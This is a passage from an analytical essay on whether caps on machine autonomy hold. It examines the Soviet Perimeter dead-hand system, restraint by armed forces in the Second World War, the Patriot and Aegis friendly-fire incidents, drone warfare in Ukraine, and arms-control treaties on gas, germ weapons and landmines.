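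Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of the arms industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, and the trigger "was never realized".

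Korobushin had said nearly the opposite nine months earlier. He described a system, already in place, that would launch every remaining missile when it sensed light, radioactivity and pressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he said it was switched off and was only for use in a crisis.

Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser on arms policy in the party's Central Committee, also described an automatic launch. In his account, the leader unblocked the system from the centre, and local sensors then fired the command rockets without further human action. He stressed that the designers expected every decision-maker to be dead by then.

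In one interview, Danilevich described a rocket that would signal "the automatic use" of the remaining weapons after a massive strike, but also said his side had rejected full automation because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

Some of this confusion may come from the word "automatic". Once the command rockets were in the air, the rest of the launch needed no crews, so a general who worried mainly about that stage could see the system as automatic even if three officers had to start it. That doesn't explain Katayev's account, in which sensors fire the command rockets. Most later writers find the evidence for a crew stronger. Yarynich had visited the bunkers, and Hoffman, who had Katayev's papers as well as Yarynich's help, concluded that people made the final decision. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. The accounts with a crew still differ in detail.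 For example, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, mentions a single man with a launch button.

AI Frontiers expresses confidence that no leader would hand over a launch decision, but if Surikov is right, two senior Soviet officials approved a plan to do almost exactly that. This would make the precedent stronger, because keeping the human role was a real choice. It would also make it less reassuring, because that choice depended on one marshal and his adviser, who rejected the plan privately, without a treaty requiring them to, and could have approved it the same way.

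The crew had little discretion. The Independent quotes Hoffman describing them as "relatively junior duty officers" who were cut off from the outside world and had nobody to negotiate with. Still, the planners who feared pangs of conscience evidently thought someone in that bunker might refuse.

### Warheads and launch authority side by side

The American nuclear stockpile grew almost ninetyfold between 1950 and 1970. The American totals below are rounded from government figures, and the Soviet totals are estimates in line with those of the Federation of American Scientists.

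| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Authority to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | The US president alone, with most bombs in civilian hands |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | The president, or senior US commanders who cannot reach him |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 | Coded locks now protect US weapons in Europe |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 | Soviet engineers are developing Perimeter |
| 1990 | 21,000 | Over 30,000 | The Soviet leader, or Perimeter's duty crew if he has switched it on and lost contact |

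Warhead totals understate the change, because missiles also became faster to use. Danilevich said that in the 1960s Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and attach its warhead, and that only 200 to 250 Soviet warheads could reach the United States. By 1970 a new missile could be ready in a minute or two. Korobushin said the command system he helped run could carry an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds.

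People kept the decision to launch even as the systems around it became almost instant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, finds that in all known cases one or more national leaders give the order and a human chain of command passes it on. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, knew of no nuclear weapon that could choose its own targets and fire without approval.

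In this case, the limit on delegation to machines lasted while capability grew. The comparison is a little unfair to limits on capability, though. The American stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to below 4,000 by 2020, and the superpowers made many of the later cuts under treaties or matching pledges. Those agreements are poor precedents for a capability halt because they limited possession and left both countries able to destroy each other. But they did require governments to give up working weapons, which keeping a person in the launch procedure did not require.

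The table also shows that requiring a human decision was a looser limit than it sounds. Both superpowers moved authority down the ranks when they feared losing their leaders, and both prepared to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed. They still required a person to decide, but no longer required that person to be the leader. One possible reason, based on Schelling's theory, is that a person differs from a machine in kind, whereas a general differs from a colonel only in degree.

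### What kept a person in the procedure

States gave up little by keeping the launch decision from machines when machines were bad at making it. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a realistic tape supplies all the sensor data expected in a real attack, so a system relying only on that data would almost certainly have classified the false alarm as a real attack. Danilevich mentioned false warnings from flocks of geese. In the earlier game, r, the risk that delegation adds, was enormous, and a state that refused to automate was mostly protecting itself.

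The advantage of delegating, g, was not small for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, if Kalashnikov's 2% is anywhere near right. It then shrank. Danilevich said better early warning and faster missiles later gave leaders time to gather a quorum, which made an automatic system pointless. He also pointed to mobile missiles and submarines, which an enemy would struggle to destroy, and said planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to retaliate.

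The cap survived here partly because capability grew. Safer submarines and quicker missiles served the purpose that an automatic trigger would have served. Supporters of autonomy caps can take this as good news, since it suggests that states can sometimes remove the temptation to delegate by investing in better weapons. But it also means that the nuclear record doesn't show a cap holding where delegation was the only way to keep up, which is the situation many companies expect to face with AI agents.

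Reciprocity explains very little of the restraint, because each side was guessing about the other. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War, so the United States could not have been matching it. Danilevich believed that the Americans had built the same type of system earlier. The American system was a set of rockets for broadcasting launch orders, and his interviewer objected that someone had to push a button. Danilevich agreed, then described how the signal travelled automatically after that.

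Secrecy also wasted whatever deterrence the system offered, because a guarantee of retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping the system hidden was "utter stupidity". Hoffman suspects, without proof, that Soviet officials feared the Americans would target the system if they learned of it. Coe and Vaynman model the same difficulty, that a state cannot prove what it has without making it easier to attack.

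Modern systems would be no easier to check, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that even on-site inspectors could not verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. Washington's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), therefore rests on trust. Nuclear restraint did last without verification, which slightly strengthens the argument for caps. But outsiders know the details of only two countries' systems, mostly from retired officials who disagree. The evidence therefore covers at most two cases, and they are not independent because the two governments were watching each other.

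### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between warning and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using decisions people had made in advance.

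The president would have a role in such a system only beforehand. The system would extend Eisenhower's pre-delegation of launch authority from commanders to a computer. It would also go further than Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, because no one in a bunker would make the final decision to launch.

Luke O'Brien replied in the same publication that the idea should not be revived. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and one of the strongest supporters of military AI, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The government did not adopt the proposal. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* later stated that nobody had seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision, which is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's article unless an essay without official backing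 doesn't count.

The technical case against letting AI launch nuclear weapons starts with the lack of data from a real nuclear exchange. Engineers would have to train the system on simulations. The Arms Control Association warns that a model trained on thousands of imaginary surprise attacks might learn to react to signs that mean nothing in practice. It could then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An officer can make that mistake too, but may also wonder why anyone would attack today. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

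The United States also has less need for such a system while its submarines can survive a first strike, but their survival depends on what rivals can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI combined with better sensors might one day locate submarines at sea. An automatic response would then become much more advantageous, and the United States would find it much harder to keep a launch rule that has required little sacrifice since the 1960s.

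## Military practice: when armed forces hold back and when they delegate to machines

Heads of state keep the nuclear launch decision for themselves, so it is a poor guide to how armed forces usually behave. Captains, pilots and gun crews make most decisions to use force, and they learn how to do so from their own service. If military habit favours human control, an autonomy cap would have support within armed forces even without a treaty. Evidence of such a habit would come from how armed forces have treated earlier limits on fighting, and from which weapons they already allow to fire without anyone's approval.

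### Three limits in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid all three when they went to war in September 1939. By October, German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. City bombing followed in 1940. Both countries had prepared for gas warfare, but neither used gas against the other.

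Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, explains the difference by organisational culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He looked for these beliefs in doctrine, plans, exercises, internal letters and memoirs, then examined accidents, such as a bomb falling on the wrong city. If the forbidden method suited a service's preferred way of fighting, he expected the service to cause such accidents itself or to treat the enemy's as a reason to escalate, and otherwise to disregard them.

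He compared this with other explanations. One is the balance of advantage, where a state breaks a limit if striking first gives it an advantage or waiting is dangerous. These incentives were strong for gas, which works best as a surprise, but much weaker for bombing, because no single raid in 1940 could do decisive damage, and for submarines, which lost little by waiting to identify a ship. Another is that all armed forces like to attack and dislike interference, in which case they should escalate every time.

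| Incident | Did it suit the service's way of fighting? | Did moving first pay? | What the service did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German submarine sights the liner Athenia | Yes | No | Sank it |
| A British submarine sights the liner Bremen | No | No | Held its fire |
| A British submarine sights another submarine | Yes | Unclear | Sank it, though it was British |
| British bombs fall on western Germany | No | No | Germany did not reply in kind |
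| German bombs fall on London | Yes | No | Britain bombed Berlin |
| British commanders learn of gas incidents | No | Yes | Ignored or hid them |
| German commanders learn of gas incidents | No | Yes | Ignored them |

Culture fits all seven outcomes. The idea that armed forces always escalate fits three. The balance of advantage implies a clear outcome in six of the cases, and it fits two of those.

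The two liners make the best comparison. International rules forbade submarines from sinking passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people on board, and Hitler, who hoped to avoid a long war with Britain, had ordered his captains to obey them. On the first evening of the war with Britain, Captain Fritz-Julius Lemp torpedoed the Athenia anyway, and 112 people died. He said he had taken it for an armed cruiser, but the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that it carried no guns. Hitler and the head of the navy could not believe that one of their submarines was responsible, but Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews to be aggressive and never miss a chance, thought it quite possible.

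Three months later the British submarine Salmon sighted the Bremen. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased it away. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so the Salmon could lawfully have sunk it. British naval officers thought of submarines as weapons for weaker countries and trained their crews to scout and to attack warships, so they had little interest in the attacks on merchant ships that the rules restricted.

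Bombing shows the same contrast with the countries reversed. In May 1940 British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without the government's approval, and Germany did not retaliate. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, existed mainly to support armies on the ground and was busy in France. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot an aircraft factory and an oil refinery east of London and hit the city, killing four people. The next day Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had taught for twenty years that bombing could break an enemy's will, and its commanders had been pressing for a wider campaign since the invasion of France.

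Commanders who disliked gas tried hard to avoid having a reason to use it. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, the Germans decided that the Polish high command could not have ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from publicising the incident. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Around a thousand civilians, as well as soldiers, died in the raid, many of them from the gas, and the Allies censored the news.

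### How far to trust the cultural explanation

Seven incidents are a small sample, and a historian who already knows the outcomes may interpret a military's culture to fit them. Legro's "culture" is also hard to separate from military usefulness. The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its own troops, so it might have decided against gas whatever its culture.

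Some of his evidence does separate them. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, an island country that depended on shipping, and it couldn't afford enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific. A cheap submarine blockade was the obvious alternative, but the navy did not seriously consider one. In 1942 British commanders played down Japan's use of gas in China, with good strategic reason, because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but they still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

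The London raid is the weakest case. Historians disagree about why Churchill retaliated, and he had asked about bombing Berlin in July, before any German bomb fell on London. One explanation is that he wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields, but Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for this and that the RAF's fighter force was not yet in desperate trouble. He adds that Churchill had long doubted that bombing could break civilian morale, and changed his mind after he became prime minister and heard the RAF's case. That fits Legro's theory, but Churchill may also have changed his mind because he had lost his main ally on land and had few other ways to hit Germany.

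### The American submarine decision

The United States should have been an easy case for restraint. It had joined the First World War largely because German submarines attacked merchant ships without warning, and it had signed the treaties banning such attacks. Legro says its navy, like Britain's, neglected the submarine between the wars. His theory therefore predicts that American captains would behave like the captain of the Salmon.

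At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's most senior officer, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a history by the submarine officer Joel Ira Holwitt, Stark and his chief planner had settled on the policy by September, so anger over the attack does not explain it. They intended to start as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call it retaliation.

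The submarine crews were not ready to attack merchant shipping. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup and Holwitt, 2010), another review of the book, describes captains who had trained to fight fast, armoured warships and had learned to be cautious. Many believed that other navies could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. They had to invent most of their tactics against merchant shipping during the war.

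With this case added, the cultural theory is right in seven of eight cases. It failed where the military gain was unusually large. Japan could not fight without imported oil and food, and American submarines could reach the ships that carried them. In the two-state game from the theory section, g was high enough to outweigh both the law and the navy's habits.

Very few people were also involved in the decision. In March 1941 a paper from the Naval War College recommended unrestricted warfare, and the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy, rejected it. Stark kept the paper and did not ask the State Department, because he knew it would never agree. No document shows that President Roosevelt or the secretary of the navy took part, although HistoryNet's reviewer finds it hard to believe that Roosevelt, who followed small details of naval business, knew nothing about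 it.

### What the services were protecting

These cases show that armed forces readily gave up methods that did not fit the war they wanted to fight, and pushed to keep or recover the ones that did. The RAF, for example, saw some use for gas but dropped the idea when gas bombs threatened to take money and aircraft space from high explosives. The restraint cannot show that armed forces prefer human judgment, because a person made every decision and no navy was choosing between a captain and a machine.

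If that pattern carries over to automation, a service will resist machines that replace the work it is proudest of and welcome machines that help with it. An air force run by pilots might insist that uncrewed aircraft take direction from a pilot flying nearby, as the US Air Force's planned ones do, but not object to a computer that shoots down missiles. This is an extrapolation from cases more than eighty years old, but it suggests that supporters of a cap should ask whose job the machine would take, and not assume that militaries generally want to keep humans in control.

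A rule also had little effect when it conflicted with a service's training. Lemp had clear orders, and Dönitz had repeated them by radio that day. But Lemp's crew had spent years learning to attack merchant ships, and their commanders had to explain the rules to them just before they sailed.

### Weapons that fire without approval

Armed forces began delegating the decision to fire long before anyone used the term AI. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or farmer, even if the soldier who laid it is hundreds of kilometres away. Once armed, a mine is completely autonomous despite having almost no capability, which makes it a clear example of how far apart the two can be.

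Warship crews delegate to machines because they have so little time to stop an attack. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon roughly 28 kilometres from a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. That leaves about a minute and a half to detect it, identify it and shoot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a last defence on many warships, reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, so it has around five seconds to hit the missile. A sailor can decide when to switch the gun to automatic, but could hardly approve each target in that time. Aegis, the larger system that coordinates an American warship's radars and missiles, also has an automatic mode for heavy attacks.

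Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects the signals of an air-defence radar and dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but nobody needs to approve the attack on a particular radar.

Apart from mines, these systems have a narrow job. Very few other things move like an incoming missile, and a military radar gives off a recognisable signal, so r, the risk that delegation adds, looks small. The gain from delegating is large because the alternative is often to lose the ship or the aircraft. Armed forces have mostly delegated where the game predicts they would, and military culture is hardly needed to explain this. Their behaviour when the conditions changed is more revealing.

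### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Despite the wording, that puts the human on the loop.

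*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of how the army moved from one mode to the other. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer told him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There, almost anything on the radar would be hostile, and hesitating would be disastrous. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft. The army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

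The job changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews had to shoot at Iraqi ballistic missiles. These arrived too fast for a person to manage each step, so the crews switched the system to automatic. There were reports of near misses on friendly aircraft but no losses. Hawley says the army came home very pleased with the system and afterwards used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the known problems of supervising automated systems, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more careful.

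During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew, who had the right to defend themselves, let it fire.

Commanders responded by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a second look and make them ready before it could fire. A few days later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready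 fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead.

The added step failed because the person who gave the order to get ready did not know, or did not remember, that it would lead to firing. Human control was therefore only formal, even though nothing could fire without an order.

The Defense Science Board's figures show why a Patriot design that had worked in 1991 was a poor fit for 2003. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. When friendly aircraft outnumber real targets by that much, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of all shots. American Patriot units mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights, but because they opened fire only 11 times, those mistakes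 made up 18% of their engagements.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It blamed the shootdowns partly on the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and on poor links between Patriot and other radars. It also found that crews operated Patriot in a "largely automatic" way, that their training taught them to trust the software, and that they needed more control.

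### A mistake with a person in charge

Giving the decision back to an officer does not remove the risk. On 22 December 2024 the American Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts, and the team in the combat centre took them for anti-ship missiles.

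The ship's captain decided to fire. The navy's investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. In its summary, published by Seawaves, the navy mentions too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and too little "forceful backup", meaning people on board did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The navy also spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, so the information the captain received was probably part of the problem.

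This case involved much more human judgment than the Patriot cases, but the result was similar. It is a single incident, and nobody knows how often officers on other ships rightly held their fire on a doubtful contact. Still, when a rule reserves the decision for a person, the protection it offers is limited by that person's information and training.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Armed forces delegate missile defence to machines because people are too slow. In Ukraine, the main pressure to delegate comes from jamming, in which one side floods the radio frequencies the other side uses to steer its drones. The radio link is most likely to fail at the end of an attack, when the drone drops towards its target and hills or buildings block the signal.

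Terminal guidance is the usual automated answer. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed and locks on to it. Software then tracks that vehicle in the video and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Both armies have used such drones. A person still chooses what to attack, so this is a much smaller delegation than a mine or a Harpy. But the pilot gives up the chance to change their mind, for instance if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance after the link has gone.

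Jamming also wastes pilots' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two in ten ordinary drones reach their targets and that terminal guidance software raises this to five in ten. A unit that needs ten hits then has to fly 20 missions instead of 50. Most attack drones need a pilot's full attention, and good pilots take time to train, so saving 30 flights eases a shortage of pilots as well as drones. The gain from delegating grows as the enemy's jammers improve.

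The next step would be software that finds a target itself after losing contact. Developers have worked on this, but there is little reliable public evidence of how often either army lets a drone choose whom to attack. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and armies have reason to keep quiet. Human control could also weaken without any change to the rule that a human selects the target. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres has seen the target well, but one who locks on from 3 kilometres may be approving a few pixels.

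Armies have also found a way to avoid jamming without replacing the pilot. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them and receive the pilot's commands through it. Jammers cannot break that connection, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its popularity shows that the armies did not want autonomy for its own sake. They wanted drones that reached their targets, and used whichever method worked. Soviet planners similarly lost interest in an automatic trigger once they had missiles that could survive an attack.

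A cable doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, though, because each drone still needs one. When labour is the constraint, the only remedies are to train more people or let each person supervise more machines.

### Command culture as a brake

People who expect armed forces to resist automation usually point to how militaries assign responsibility. Someone answers for every weapon, and officers who will be blamed for a mistake have a reason to want a say in the decision. The navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). After the F-18 shootdown in 2003, an army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the missile in flight.

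Hawley thought that reprimand unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. His objection points to a weakness in the argument, because holding officers responsible can make them more willing to rely on automation, particularly if the service has taught them that the system is usually right. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine may lose the ship and will have to explain why they ignored a warning, while one who lets it fire can say that they followed procedure.

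Services also punish some violations more severely than others. Germany sent the bomber crews who hit London by mistake to the infantry, whereas Lemp was hardly rebuked for sinking the Athenia. Later in the month of that sinking, a German naval staff officer suggested quietly allowing submarines to sink darkened ships, provided that captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order, though one of his biographers says this was official practice. Either way, discipline restrains behaviour that a service wants to stop much more than behaviour it secretly approves of.

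Commanders also fear losing control of force, and the Patriot record is the best evidence here for supporters of a cap. The early guidance against automatic mode and the decision to put launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown both came from inside the army. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Armed forces can evidently take a decision back from a machine and keep it for years.

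The restriction might have let ballistic missiles through, because they often arrive before anyone can ask the air force for permission. Hawley says the new rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested under the kind of attack that had led crews in 1991 to abandon the earlier limit almost immediately and choose automatic mode.

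The army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training by much. By then, American rules had long required "positive human control" over automated air defences. Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that it had little effect on how the army built or used these defences. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

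## Treaty histories: bans on use compared with bans on possession

An army can drop a self-imposed limit whenever it likes, so governments sign treaties partly to make limits harder to drop. Over the past century, they have restricted the use of some weapons and banned the possession of others. Most autonomy caps are closer to a use restriction, because the state or company keeps a system that could act alone and promises not to let it. If states usually went back to using the weapons they had kept once they were at war, that would weaken the case for autonomy caps.

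The table sets out eight agreements. The times in the last column are rough estimates for a country with modern industry.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Who checks | What went wrong | Way back to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using gas or germs in war | Nobody | Several countries gassed enemies who could not reply | Hours or days, from existing stocks |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or holding germ weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme | Months, in a country that makes vaccines |
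| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side's inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Russia tested a banned missile and the United States left | Days for a test, years for a large force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons | An international inspectorate | Syria went on using gas after it joined | Days for chlorine, months or more for nerve agents |
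| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | Nobody | Nothing serious so far | Probably months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Making, holding or using anti-personnel mines | States report on their own stocks | Five of Russia's neighbours left | Six months' notice, then time to buy or make mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Making, holding or using most cluster munitions | States report on their own stocks | Lithuania left, and the main users never joined | The same as for mines |
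| New START, 2010 | Deploying more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads each | Each side's inspectors until 2020, and satellites | It expired with no successor | Weeks for bombers, months or years for missiles |

### Poison gas under two kinds of ban

The first modern attempt to ban gas failed quickly. A declaration at The Hague in 1899 forbade projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that a canister was not a projectile. But according to CNAS, Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without much effect. Both sides soon stopped pretending to follow the rule.

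The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed an earlier loophole by banning the use of gas in war regardless of how an army delivered it, but making and storing gas remained lawful. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, which made it a promise not to use gas first. When the Second World War began, the major powers each had a stockpile with which to retaliate. They barely used gas on one another's troops during the six-year war.

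The protocol did much less to protect countries without gas. Italy, which had ratified it, attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had only signed it, used gas in China. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and in the 1980s Iraq killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians with it. None of the victims could retaliate with gas when these attacks began. CNAS says Iran used gas as well, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

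The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was meant to eliminate chemical weapons. Each member declares its stocks and factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the stocks being destroyed, and then visit ordinary chemical plants that could make the same substances. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect.

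There have been violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine and sarin after Syria joined, so the government had either hidden some of its stock or made more. In 2018 a nerve agent that no country had declared poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced the year before that it had finished destroying its stockpile.

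Nobody has used gas on the scale of Iraq's attacks since the convention took effect. This is probably partly because better conventional weapons gave armies less reason to want gas, but a government that has destroyed its nerve agents also has to make more before it can use them. The convention is weakest where there is no such delay. Chlorine purifies drinking water and police forces use tear gas, so countries may hold both as long as they don't use them as weapons. Inspectors have found a riot-control gas in samples from the front in Ukraine. For chemicals like these, a possession ban works only as a use ban. AI is more like chlorine than sarin in this respect, since hardly anyone would propose giving it up entirely.

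### Germ weapons and blinding lasers: two bans without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned its members from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to CNAS, the Soviet government was building its second generation of biological weapons when it signed the treaty.

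The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention by running a secret weapons programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Western governments got a clear picture of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. By then the violation, the largest in the history of arms control, had lasted about twenty years.

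Yet there is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union breaking the 1925 protocol's ban on using these weapons in war, even though it broke the ban on possessing them. One likely reason is that a laboratory growing anthrax looks much like one making a vaccine, whereas an epidemic in an enemy's army would invite suspicion and possibly nuclear retaliation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detection was low for making the weapon and high for using it.

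Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose the secrets of drug companies and its own biodefence work. Inspections of data centres would face the same objections.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers did almost the reverse, letting countries own such lasers but not use them in war or transfer them to anyone. There are no inspections, and no country keeps a stock of them for retaliation. A Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon during the negotiations, and CNAS says many armed forces could build one, but none has fielded any.

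The protocol may have lasted because it restricts so little. It bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily, and rangefinders that might injure an eye by accident. Soldiers also have plenty of other ways to stop an enemy. The case shows that a use ban can last three decades without inspectors, but it fails the test of whether states had to give anything up to comply.

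### Landmines: the same weapon under two rules

Comparing rules across different weapons is risky because the weapons differ in usefulness. Landmines allow a better comparison because governments first tried a conditional rule on them and then a total ban.

A 1980 protocol set the conditional rule. Armies could lay mines near a town only if there was a military target nearby or if they fenced or marked the minefield. They could scatter mines from aircraft only if they could record where the mines fell or if the mines would disable themselves later. CNAS calls the record of such rules "a miserable failure". Many armies ignored the protocol's conditions, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries.

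In 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires members to give up anti-personnel mines completely. Members have since destroyed more than 53 million mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the campaign against mines, counted 166 members before the recent withdrawals took effect. The total ban has changed more behaviour than the conditional rule did, but part of the difference comes from who joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and many members did not expect to need mines to stop an enemy.

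Five countries that did have such an enemy have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). The three Baltic states gave notice in the summer of 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Their exits took effect that December and Finland's soon after. Poland's was the last, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Abramson calls the five departures the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty (*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Only two countries, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, joined in 2025.

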